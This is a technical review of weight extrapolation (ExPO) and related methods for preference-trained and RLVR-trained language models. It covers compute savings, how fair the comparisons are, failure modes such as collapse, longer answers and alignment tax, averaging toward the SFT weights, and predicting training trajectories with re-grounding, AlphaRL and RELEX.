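Testing one value of alpha, including generating and scoring the answers, takes about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Testing five values takes roughly half an hour, which brings the total, with the 20% run's 2.5 GPU-hours, to about 3 GPU-hours, a quarter of the full run's 12. The search can also use cheaper hardware than training, since it can run on a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while training used eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each.

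That total applies only if the developer already knows to stop at 20%. Zheng and colleagues learned this by training at 10, 20 and 40%, which takes about 8.5 GPU-hours altogether. Testing 13 values of alpha on those runs takes about another hour, for a total of nearly 10. A developer who had to repeat this search for a new model would save very little compute over a full run. Choosing 40% at the outset would take about 5 GPU-hours and produce a model slightly worse than the full run.

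The 20% run needs about 49,000 fewer preference pairs than the full run. If people have to label those pairs, that saving is probably worth more than nine hours of GPU time. However, the search needs a reward model. Good ones for general chat are free to download, but for a specialised subject the developer might have to train one, which also takes preference pairs.

### Is the comparison fair?

Zheng and colleagues chose alpha for each extrapolated model using about 1,000 held-out prompts, which were not used for the plain models. In the 2024 version of the paper, they tested whether this advantage explains the results by training each plain model further on the labeled held-out preference pairs. The scores are mean rewards on the same prompts.

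| Share of the steps | Plain | With extra training on the held-out pairs | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 3.33 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

The extra pairs were clearly a poor substitute for extrapolation, but 1,000 pairs make only about eight batches of 128, too few to be expected to do much. The extrapolated models' main advantage was having their settings chosen with a reward model. The prompts used for that choice mattered less, since picking one of five alphas takes very little information from them and AlpacaEval uses different prompts. A stricter control would use the same reward model to choose the learning rate, beta and number of steps for plain training.

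The experiments include part of that control. Raising the learning rate or switching the optimiser to RMSProp brought the plain 20% run's held-out reward to at most 5.33, well below the 6.08 that extrapolation reached. Zheng and colleagues did not report win rates for these variants or try a smaller beta, the change that extrapolation most resembles.

Choosing alpha by reward score also means that the score overstates how well a short run has caught up with a full one. The extrapolated 10% run has a higher held-out reward than the plain full run (5.82 against 5.66) but a lower length-controlled win rate (16.3% against 17.3%). The extrapolated 10%, 40% and 100% runs have almost the same reward, but the 100% run's win rate is more than three and a half points higher than those of the other two.

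The choice of baseline matters even more. A developer who runs the search on a short run can also run it on a full run for less than half a GPU-hour more, and the extrapolated full run scores 20.2%. Measured against that score, extrapolation closes 60% of the 10% run's gap and only 36% of the 40% run's. The extrapolated 20% run is still ahead, but by only 1.1 points, around half a standard error. The cautious reading is that 20% of the training plus extrapolation did as well as full training plus extrapolation. That is still a striking result, and a better argument for ExPO than its win over a full run without extrapolation.

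According to the 2024 version of the paper, each short run had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the 20% run ended with very small updates. This is the right comparison for someone planning a short run. Someone who stops a 478-step run at step 96, while the updates are still large, would have noisier weights, and extrapolation amplifies that noise along with the rest of the weight change. These experiments don't show whether such a checkpoint extrapolates equally well.

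GPT-4 models supplied the preference labels and also judged the answers, so extrapolation may be amplifying preferences that the labeler and judge share. People did not compare the extrapolated models' answers with those of the original models. Some of the twelve released models improved even though they were not trained on UltraFeedback's labels, which is evidence against this concern, but GPT-4 judged those models too.

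### What later work adds

Later papers mostly build new methods on the same idea instead of repeating the 20% experiment. The closest to preference training is by He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They work with iterative DPO, using the last round's model as the reference for the next, and they add an extrapolation step between rounds. If $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ are the models that two successive rounds of training produce, the next round starts from

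$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \hat\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\left(\frac{\hat\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\hat\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This applies the earlier formula for an extrapolated model to the change made by one round of training. It is a form of Nesterov momentum, an established way to speed up optimisation by carrying each step a little further. The next round of training can correct errors in the extrapolation, which ExPO cannot do.

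He and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct. Two rounds with extrapolation gave a raw win rate of 37.5%, about the same as the 37.7% from three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, and the answers were noticeably shorter. That is a third fewer rounds, a much smaller reduction than the four-fifths in the Zephyr experiment. After three rounds each, the length-controlled win rates were 31.7% with extrapolation and 30.0% without, but chance could easily produce that difference.

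Their theory also implies a tradeoff in extrapolation. The bound on how far the final model falls short of the best possible reward has two parts. Error from too few rounds of training shrinks in proportion to $1-\alpha$, while error from too little data grows in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$. An alpha of 0.5 halves the first and doubles the second. If something similar holds for ExPO, extrapolation should work better for a model trained with few updates on plenty of data than for one that saw few preference pairs. A shortened Zephyr run has both few updates and few pairs.

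The theory doesn't extend to ExPO itself, though. He and colleagues describe ExPO as the special case of their method with a single round, and they object that its assumption that a better model lies further along the line lacks theoretical support. Their method returns the last model before extrapolation, so with one round it would return the plain DPO model. The bound also only makes sense for alphas below 1.

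The two papers' results for Snorkel's iterative-DPO model suggest how uncertain the win rates are. Zheng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 24.0%, which they raised to 26.4% with ExPO. He and colleagues' figures imply 26.4% for the same model without extrapolation. Different settings for generating answers could explain the gap. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, but a two-point gain from ExPO is no larger than what a change of set-up can produce.

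Other work changes which part of the weight change gets extended. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, split the change that DPO made to each weight matrix of Llama 2 7B into components ordered by size, using singular value decomposition, and extended only the largest:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the part of the change that lies along the top $k$ directions. They set alpha to 1.25 and used six directions per matrix, because six were enough to reproduce the trained model's resistance to harmful requests to within a percentage point. They wanted to make safety training survive later fine-tuning, so their tests don't show whether ordinary answers get better. But if six directions out of thousands contain most of what the model learned from preference training, much of what ExPO multiplies may be noise.

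*PEO* (2025) trains separate models for aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness, averages their weights, and then adds each model's change from the SFT model, scaled by its own coefficient (alpha). A developer can then push further towards one aim than another, but has to search over several alphas instead of one.

Extrapolating further doesn't always help. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) adds scaled weight changes for helpfulness and harmlessness to Llama 3.1 8B, and its scores peak at a scale of about 1.0. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) extrapolates while the model is generating answers instead of in the weights. Doubling the change from preference training left scores for first answers on MT-Bench about the same (8.51, from 8.56) and lowered scores for second answers in a conversation (7.06, from 7.39). Both results are consistent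 with the Zephyr ones, because a model whose training already went far enough has nothing to recover, and the best alpha for it is zero. But a developer can't assume that a given model has room left to improve.

Extrapolation has had mixed results outside preference training. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a pretrained model through its SFT version made it worse, and they reasoned that this was because SFT isn't aimed at preferences. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports better models from extrapolating at the SFT stage, but gives no mathematical proof of why this works. *EpiCoDe* (2025) extrapolated models fine-tuned on particular tasks and found improvement in 80% of its experiments on DeepSeek 7B Chat and the Qwen2 family. So the direction of SFT can also be worth extending, at least when there is a test for the task that SFT was meant to teach.

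*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies RLVR, in which a program checks each answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it finds the same rise and fall with distance as in the toy model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated models trained to write code. Their code ran out of time or memory less often but gave wrong answers more often, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

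## When does weight extrapolation fail, and what does it make worse?

Weight extrapolation uses a single alpha to enlarge the entire difference between the SFT model and the trained model. Part of that difference is the tendency to give better answers that the developers wanted, but the rest may include a habit of writing longer answers, some lost skill at arithmetic and noise from that particular training run. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that ExPO works only if training stopped short of the best point and the weight change points towards answers that people would really prefer. The second condition is harder to check in advance, because a short run can score well even if it moved the weights the wrong way.

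### A better short run can be a worse starting point

Zheng and colleagues repeated the 20% Zephyr run with other data orders, learning rates, optimisers and numbers of passes, and searched for the best alpha each time. The table gives mean rewards on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. These are not comparable with scores on AlpacaEval prompts, where the plain full run scores 6.16 rather than 5.66.

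| Change to the 20% run | Reward before extrapolation | Best alpha | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad as the optimiser | 3.42 | 15 | 6.25 |
| None (one pass, AdamW, ordinary learning rate) | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 |
| Three passes over the pairs | 4.47 | none helped | – |
| RMSProp as the optimiser | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 |
| Two passes over the pairs | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 |
| Pairs with the longest margins first | 5.05 | 0.4 | 5.11 |
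| Twice the learning rate | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 |
| Four times the learning rate | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 |

The two runs with the lowest rewards before extrapolation had the highest rewards after it. Every change that improved the short run lowered the reward that extrapolation could reach, and none of the changed runs caught up with the plain full run. A developer who tuned the short run by its reward before extrapolation would have quadrupled the learning rate and ended with a reward of 5.52 after extrapolation, compared with 6.08 under the ordinary settings. Developers who plan to extrapolate should instead tune the short run by its reward after extrapolation.

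The two-weight model from the previous section shows how this can happen. SFT ended at (1, 2), the best weights were (2, 2.2), and quality was 100 minus 50 times the squared distance from them. Suppose the second weight controls answer length. The original short run ended at (1.2, 2.1) with a quality of 67.5, and extrapolation could raise this to 96.4. Now suppose a run with a higher learning rate ends at (1.5, 2.5), having moved the length weight as far as the other weight. Its quality starts higher, at 83, but extrapolation can raise it only to 84, with an alpha of 0.2.

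In this toy model, how well extrapolation works depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the weight change and the direction from the SFT weights to the best weights. If the best weights are a distance $D$ from the SFT weights, the nearest point on the extrapolation line is $D\sin\varphi$ away from them. Extrapolation therefore recovers a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of the possible improvement, which is 93% for the first run and 69% for the second. This share doesn't depend on how far a run has gone, because alpha can make up for any distance.

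The real learning-rate results also suggest that doubling the rate changed the direction in which the weights moved. If it had only moved them twice as far along the same line, the best alpha would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.75, and the peak reward would have stayed at 6.08. The search found a best alpha of 0.5 and a peak reward of 5.54.

Repeating the same pairs seems to limit extrapolation more than the size of the weight change does. Extrapolation raised the 40% run, with 191 steps on pairs it saw only once, from 5.30 to 5.80, but raised a run with about as many steps spread over two passes only from 4.93 to 5.06. The short runs with several passes had probably overfitted their 12,200 pairs, so part of their weight change was specific to those pairs. For the run with three passes, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the weight change had become too large for the first-order approximation.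 Size alone is not a convincing explanation, because three passes make about 290 updates, while the full run made 478 at the same learning rate and still gained slightly from extrapolation, from 5.66 to 5.81.

The sorted data gives the clearest evidence about direction, since that run used the usual number of steps and settings. Putting the pairs with the longest margins first left the short run 0.68 ahead before extrapolation but 0.97 behind afterwards. At 10% of the steps, sorting cut the best alpha from 8 to 0.2, and at 40% no alpha improved the model. Even before extrapolation, the models trained on sorted pairs wrote longer answers than the best extrapolated models usually did, so extrapolating them mostly added unwanted length.

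Each row of the table describes one run, scored by one reward model with no correction for length. AdaGrad's small lead over AdamW could easily be due to chance or to its longer answers (603 tokens against 567). The drop from 6.08 to about 5.5 or less is larger, and it recurs when the data, optimiser, learning rate or number of passes changes.

### Results with other training algorithms

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to models that a Princeton group had trained with seven preference-training algorithms other than DPO, searching alphas from 0.1 to 0.5. The Mistral models share one SFT model, which scores 2.97, and the Llama models share another, which scores 1.93.

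| Algorithm | Main feature | Mistral 7B, reward before and after | Llama 3 8B, reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Ranks answers by their probability | 4.71 → 4.73 | 3.02 → 3.15 |
| SLiC-HF | Stops pushing once the gap is wide enough | 4.90 → 5.16 | 4.06 → 4.68 |
| IPO | Aims at a gap of fixed size | 4.97 → 5.44 | 4.75 → 4.86 |
| CPO | Needs no reference model | 4.86 → 5.01 | 4.04 → 4.75 |
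| KTO | Labels single answers as good or bad | 3.84 → no gain | 4.48 → 4.67 |
| R-DPO | Adds a length penalty to DPO | 5.53 → 5.73 | 4.25 → 4.64 |
| SimPO | Uses the average log-probability per token | 5.88 → 5.95 | 4.89 → 5.21 |

Thirteen of the fourteen models improved. The algorithm does not reliably predict how much a model improves, since IPO gained the most on Mistral and the least on Llama. Four of the Llama models did best at 0.5, the largest alpha in the search, so they might have gained more from a larger value.

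The exception was the KTO model, which no alpha in the range improved, even though it was the weakest of the Mistral models and so might have seemed to have the most to gain from further movement. A model can score badly because its run was too short or because the run went in a poor direction, and extrapolation can fix only the first problem. The search did not include negative alphas, which would have moved the KTO model back towards its SFT weights.

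### Outright collapse

Too large an alpha makes any model worse, as 4 did for the 20% run. The logit approximation from the previous section, which raises the ratio of the trained to the SFT probabilities to the power alpha, suggests what happens at higher values. Suppose that at the end of a complete answer, the SFT model stops with a probability of 60% and the trained model with 50%, because training favoured longer answers. An alpha of 0.5 lowers the probability of stopping to 45%, 2.5 to 27% and 8 to 4%, and at 25 the model practically never stops there.

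Extrapolation also amplifies noise in the same way. Suppose chance differences between batches doubled the probability of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 0.02%. An alpha of 8 doubles it eight more times, to about 5%, or one token in twenty, which is enough to turn the output into gibberish.

Zheng and colleagues saw similar problems when they extrapolated from a pretrained model through its SFT version. The resulting models sometimes had trouble producing the token that ends an answer, or printed the chat format's special markers by mistake. SFT usually has a higher learning rate and more steps than preference training, and it teaches a chat format that the pretrained model lacks. It can raise a marker's probability at a given position from almost zero to almost one, and amplifying such a large change distorts the rest of the distribution. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also warn against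 extrapolating between two separately trained preference models, since the difference between them may not point towards better answers.

Storm-7B, trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, collapsed at an alpha of only 0.1. Zheng and colleagues think it had probably overfitted the reward model that labelled its training pairs. Repeated rounds alone are not enough to cause this, because Snorkel's and Salesforce's iterative-DPO models both improved at an alpha of 0.3. For models whose weights have moved a long way, Zheng's team suggests using checkpoints from the middle of training. The change since a recent checkpoint is smaller than the change since SFT and may better reflect the direction in which the model is still improving.

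### Answers get longer, or shorter

Extrapolating the 20% run at its best alpha lengthened its average answer from 294 to 567 tokens, well above the 319-token average of the preferred answers it learned from in UltraFeedback. The model therefore has to generate nearly twice as many tokens for each question. If it is heavily used, the extra compute could soon exceed the roughly nine GPU-hours saved in training.

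Extrapolation lengthens answers only because preference training had begun to. A study of mathematical reasoning in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* shows the reverse. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a version called DeepScaleR, which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had made both more accurate and less wordy. The researchers mixed the two models' logits to extrapolate beyond DeepScaleR, then trained the starting model for 200 steps to imitate the mixture. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

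| Model | Tokens per answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4,699 | 80.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 3,030 | 85.2% |
| Extrapolated, alpha 0.5 | 2,982 | 85.2% |
| Extrapolated, alpha 1 | 2,897 | 85.0% |
| Extrapolated, alpha 4 | 2,844 | 84.0% |
| Extrapolated, alpha 9 | 2,713 | 81.6% |

Answers kept getting shorter as alpha grew. Accuracy held steady at first, but then most of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. A moderate alpha would have been useful to a developer who wanted cheaper answers.

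### A larger alignment tax

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks that the preference pairs hardly cover, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues tested their models on six standard benchmarks and found that ExPO increased this tax in most cases. The short Zephyr runs had lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and raised them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. ExPO made both changes larger. The extra tax was usually smaller for the twelve released models, as one would expect from their smaller alphas.

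Some of the loss may come from the test format. Zheng's team points out that the benchmark questions are formatted differently from the chat prompts used in training, and this mismatch could lower scores more for a model that has moved further towards chat. Still, a higher win rate doesn't show that a model meant for both conversation and arithmetic has improved overall.

Chat ability itself can suffer without any effect on the win rate, because AlpacaEval asks for only one answer per conversation. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* reports MT-Bench scores for the first and second answers in a conversation. The experiments extrapolate logits instead of weights, with an alpha of 1, and the results for Qwen2.5 7B depend on how DPO had changed the model:

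| Preference training | Second-answer score: SFT model | After DPO | Extrapolated | Length-controlled win rate: after DPO | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all weights | 7.01 | 7.80 | 8.28 | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| DPO on one added layer | 7.01 | 6.70 | 5.58 | 25.7% | 31.0% |

DPO on all the weights improved second answers, and extrapolation improved them further. Training one added layer made them slightly worse, and extrapolation then made them much worse, although the win rate rose by over five points. If training has already lowered second-answer scores, extrapolation may therefore lower them further, but it can also lower scores that training raised. In Llama 3.2 3B, full DPO raised the second-answer score from 5.53 to 6.51, and extrapolation then lowered it to 5.30.

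### Averaging back towards the SFT model

If moving forward along the line increases the alignment tax, moving back should reduce it. Averaging the SFT and trained weights is ExPO with an alpha between −1 and 0, where −0.5 is the midpoint. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested averaging on OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Their main training method repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, picked the best with a reward model and fine-tuned the model on those. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell throughout, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

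The team compared averaging with several other methods for limiting the loss of other skills, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting training to low-rank updates, and penalising differences from the SFT model's outputs. All of them reduced this loss but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the other skills than nearly every alternative. Replaying pretraining text during preference training did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed text as preference data.

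The comparison included early stopping, so it is relevant to undertrained models. The results suggest that a developer worried about the alignment tax would usually do better to train for longer, then average the weights with those from before preference training, than to stop early. Averaging also lets the developer choose the trade-off afterwards, without further training. The evidence comes mainly from a small model and older language tests, which did not include arithmetic.

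Lin and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model in which two classifiers each rely on $n$ features, $n_o$ of them shared, and every feature fails with probability $p$. They compare the average gain in accuracy from averaging the classifiers when their tasks are alike, $\xi^{(1)}$, and when the tasks have nothing in common, $\xi^{(2)}$:

$$\xi^{(1)}-\xi^{(2)} = G\!\left(\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}\right) - G(n)$$

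Here $G(m)$ is a cumulative distribution function evaluated at $(1-p)\sqrt m$, so it never falls as $m$ grows, and $m$ acts as a count of useful features. With no shared features, the first count is $2n$, as if the averaged model had twice as many features. When all the features are shared, the two terms are equal and similarity brings no extra benefit. An SFT model and its preference-trained successor presumably share most of their features, since preference training changes the weights so little. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit, but probably not a large one.

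It also suggests that averaging should help most in the early layers, where chat and translation look most alike because both need the basic properties of language that those layers handle. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and left the others as trained, both the reward and the scores on other tasks rose. They turned this into a method called heterogeneous model averaging, which splits the network into three parts and searches for the averaging ratios, one for each part, that give the highest reward while keeping the mean ratio fixed. Splitting the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well.

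The method brought small improvements to two finished Zephyr models.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 raw win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B beta | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

Zephyr 7B beta is also one of the twelve models that Zheng's team extrapolated. Moving its weights forward with an alpha of 0.1 raised its raw win rate by 0.9 points, and moving them partly back raised it by 1.2 points. Both gains are about the size of the standard error. Three epochs of training had most likely brought the model close to its peak, where small moves in either direction hardly change how often a judge prefers its answers. The scores on other tasks are then a reason to prefer moving back.

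Developers can also average between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes linear interpolation towards initialisation, a step that also appears in WARP, an earlier method built on weight averaging. If a round began with the model $\pi^{\text{init}}_{k-1}$ and training turned it into $\pi_{k-1}$, the next round starts from

$$\pi^{\text{init}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{\text{init}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

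With $\eta$ at 1, training continues from the latest model. The answers may lose variety, which can leave later rounds with nothing to improve, and any bad habits that later training can't undo will remain. A smaller $\eta$ removes part of every change, good or bad. He and colleagues instead extrapolated between rounds in their accelerated version of iterative DPO. Extrapolating makes more sense when each round stops short and its labels are reliable, while averaging back toward the earlier model is safer once the model has begun to exploit its reward model.

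### Finding out which way to move

Since averaging and extrapolation lie on one line, a developer can test both in a single search. Building models at alphas of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 takes no training, and based on the Zephyr search, scoring each would take about five minutes. The developer should evaluate each model's answers to held-out prompts, using a reward score or a length-corrected win rate, and also test any skills that matter to users. For a very short training run, the search has to include much larger positive alphas.

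The reward model used in this search should be different from the one that supplied the training signal. Otherwise the search may select more extrapolation for a model that is already overoptimised. Zheng and colleagues chose one that had not been used for labelling or for training any of their models.

If the length-controlled score still rises at positive alphas and the other test scores hold steady, the model is probably undertrained in a way that extrapolation can fix. If the reward rises only when answers get longer, or falls at both positive and negative alphas, the model has little to gain from extrapolation. Further training on new pairs can still help, because training can move the weights in a different direction.

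Chat quality will often improve as alpha moves in one direction and arithmetic as it moves in the other, so no alpha is best for both. The developer can decide beforehand how many points the arithmetic score may drop, then choose the alpha with the best chat score within that limit. Small drops are hard to detect, though, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 1.4 points.

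## Can the rest of a training run be predicted from its start?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), researchers have used the first fifth of a run to predict a model that performs about as well as the fully trained one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks each answer, rather than from preference training. The few measurements of DPO runs suggest that their weights follow a more curved path, which would make them harder to predict.

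ExPO draws a line through two sets of weights, and the developer has to search for alpha. But if a run saves its weights every few steps, the developer can also measure how fast and how steadily they are moving. If they move steadily, the first 100 steps indicate roughly where the weights will be at step 500.

### Straight lines in RLVR

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* uses weights saved throughout RLVR runs and fits a straight line to each weight's value against the step number. For each line, it computes R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. Its 13 settings are listed in a table as twelve RLVR runs and one SFT run for comparison. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the tasks include mathematics and following instructions that a program can check.

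The median R² for weights was between 0.73 and 0.87 in the RLVR runs and 0.43 in the SFT run. The team also had the starting model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and tracked the log-probability of every token in those fixed solutions during training. The median R² for these log-probabilities was 0.73 to 0.84 under RLVR and 0.34 under SFT. Words such as "wait" and "but" grew steadily more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed.

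A weight that wandered at random would have an average R² of about 0.4 against time. The RLVR runs were clearly straighter than this baseline, but the SFT run was not. The comparison with SFT is weak because it rests on one run, whose learning rate of $10^{-3}$ was a thousand times the rate in most of the RLVR runs.

### Why noisy rewards might straighten the path

In GRPO, the main algorithm in these experiments, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so training discourages sound steps in solutions that later go wrong and reinforces mistakes in solutions that recover. The team argues that these errors mostly cancel out over many answers, while the pattern common to successful answers accumulates. Because that pattern changes little during training, the weights keep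 moving in much the same direction.

They also derive an approximation for the GRPO gradient. If $\bar p$ is the share of answers that are correct and $v_R$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of correct answers at the start of training, then

$$g \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}}\; v_R$$

The direction $v_R$ is fixed, and only the multiplier changes, from 0.5 when 20% of answers are correct to 1 at 50% and 2 at 80%. The derivation assumes that the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the gradient of each answer's log-probability to remain nearly constant, and the approximation gets worse as they move away. The derivation doesn't depend on the rewards being noisy, so it supports the claim that the weights follow a straight path, but not the claim that noisy rewards are the cause.

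The team tested three other explanations:

- **Small updates.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold left the median at 0.84, although the model's accuracy fell.
- **The optimiser.** AdamW averages recent gradients, which might smooth the path. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which does no averaging, the median was 0.81.
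- **Earlier SFT.** Weights also moved almost linearly when RLVR started from a pretrained model that had not gone through SFT.

In a direct test of noise, reversing the SFT training signal on randomly chosen tokens raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. Reversing the signal for whole answers, cut off at a random point, raised it to 0.57. Adding more noise made the path straighter up to a point, then less straight. Noise therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but adding it closed less than half the gap between SFT and a typical RLVR run.

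### Alternating real and predicted steps

The simplest way to use a straight path is to extend the line through the weights at two steps, $t_0$ and $t_1$, to a later step. With $t_0=0$ this is ExPO. The team recommends a $t_0$ about 20 to 30% of the way through the available steps, which leaves out the unsteady start of training. As in the ExPO experiments, the predicted model improves as the line is extended and then gets worse. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a predicted step of about 900 (an alpha of 2). Small errors in the estimated direction grow in proportion to the distance, and beyond the peak they outweigh the benefit of extending the line further.

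Periodic re-grounding limits this error by returning to real training. The developer trains for $m$ steps, moves the weights by $n$ times the average update from those steps, and then trains again from the new position. With $m=20$ and $n=100$, each cycle covers the distance of 120 steps but requires only 20 steps of training. Raising the learning rate is not a substitute, because the gradient from a single step is almost pure noise, with a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. Averaging over 20 steps or more reveals that direction before the weights are moved further along it.

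The table compares ordinary RLVR with re-grounding after the same number of real training steps. The four tests are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and a programming test.

| Real steps | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, re-grounded | Average of four tests, ordinary | Average of four tests, re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7% | 33.2% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 33.9% | 36.7% | 43.5% | 45.6% |
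| 800 | 34.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 38.3% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 46.8% |

Re-grounding beat ordinary training at all four budgets, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. The gain came from mathematics, since re-grounding did worse on the programming test at two budgets.

The paper's headline speed-up of 6.1 times is for reaching 38% on AIME 2024, which took 1,100 steps with ordinary training and 180 real steps with re-grounding at 20 real steps per cycle. Those nine cycles cover the distance of 1,080 steps, so each predicted step helped about as much as a real one. The speed-up for reaching 40% was only 1.6 times. That took 900 real steps, on a schedule that alternated 100 real and 100 predicted steps, and each predicted step helped only about two-thirds as much as a real one.

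AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 38% and 40% is less than one problem. Accuracy was rising so slowly by then that a tiny difference in score corresponds to hundreds of training steps, so any speed-up measured this way is unstable. A developer who wants the best possible model should expect a speed-up closer to 1.6 times than to 6.1 times.

### Extrapolating the outputs

The same team also tried extrapolating logits and left the weights alone. At each token, both checkpoints compute their logits, and the method extends the difference between them:

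$$l_{t'} = l_{t_0} + \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(l_{t_1}-l_{t_0})$$

This raised accuracy from standard RLVR's 41.9% to 44.6% on AIME 2024, from 88.0% to 89.0% on MATH-500 and from 17.9% to 19.8% on the programming test. The average gain over four tests was 1.9 points. The team suggests that extrapolated outputs keep the improvement from earlier training while avoiding problems that RLVR can cause late in a run, such as overfitting or less varied answers.

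Running two models roughly doubles the computing time for every answer, so the method suits a model that will answer few questions. It also doesn't produce the single set of weights that re-grounding requires to continue training.

### AlphaRL: one component per matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) used singular value decomposition to split the change that training made to each weight matrix into components. They kept only the largest component and rescaled it to the size of the whole change. Models rebuilt this way had, on average, 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning problems.

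Their method, AlphaRL, tracks this component over the early checkpoints and fits a linear relation between it and accuracy on MATH-500. It then solves for the component at which predicted accuracy equals the fully trained model's. The table shows average scores on six tests for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the DAPO algorithm.

| Share of the run | Plain checkpoint | With AlphaRL | Share of the gap to the full run closed |
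|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.5 | 38.9 | 19% |
| 10% | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46% |
| 20% | 42.3 | 47.1 | 43% |
| 30% | 44.6 | 50.2 | 64% |
| 40% | 46.3 | 53.3 | 99% |
| 50% | 49.4 | 53.0 | 91% |
| 100% | 53.4 | – | – |

Cai and colleagues base their claim of a speed-up of up to 2.5 times on the 40% row. From 20% of the run, AlphaRL closed between a third and 43% of the gap on this model and the four others they trained with DAPO, much less than ExPO recovered on the 20% Zephyr run. The training algorithm also matters. From 40% of the run, AlphaRL closed about 60% of the gap in GRPO training and less than half in RLOO training.

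The experiments also gave AlphaRL information that a developer wouldn't have. Cai and colleagues measured each early checkpoint's accuracy as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer would have to guess before the full run was over. MATH-500 was also one of the six tests in the average, so part of the evaluation used problems that had also been used to set the weights.

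### RELEX: fitting a line to the main direction

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, published a method called RELEX in May 2026 that needs neither accuracy scores nor a target. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Save the weights at every step of a short run and subtract the starting weights from each copy.
2. Find the single direction $v$ that accounts for most of these changes, using singular value decomposition.
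3. Measure how far the matrix had moved along $v$ at each step, and fit a straight line $c(t)=at+b$ to these distances.
4. To predict step $T$, start from the original weights and move a distance $aT+b$ along $v$.

AlphaRL decomposes each checkpoint separately, so its main component can change direction from one checkpoint to the next. RELEX finds one direction for all the checkpoints. A direction here is a fixed pattern of change across every weight in the matrix.

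Suppose a matrix has only two weights, and the developer saves them at steps 10, 20 and 30. The changes below are invented numbers, in thousandths.

| Step | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Distance along the main direction | Distance off it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 2.8 | −0.10 |
| 100 (predicted) | 7.36 | 5.52 | 9.2 | 0 |

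The main direction is (0.8, 0.6), so the distance along it at step 20 is 1.70 × 0.8 + 1.40 × 0.6 = 2.2. The line that best fits the three distances is $c(t) = 0.09t + 0.2$, which gives 9.2 at step 100. Multiplying 9.2 by (0.8, 0.6) gives the predicted changes. ExPO would instead multiply the step-30 change by 100/30, giving 7.67 and 5.33. This would also enlarge the stray movement from −0.10 to −0.33, while RELEX drops it.

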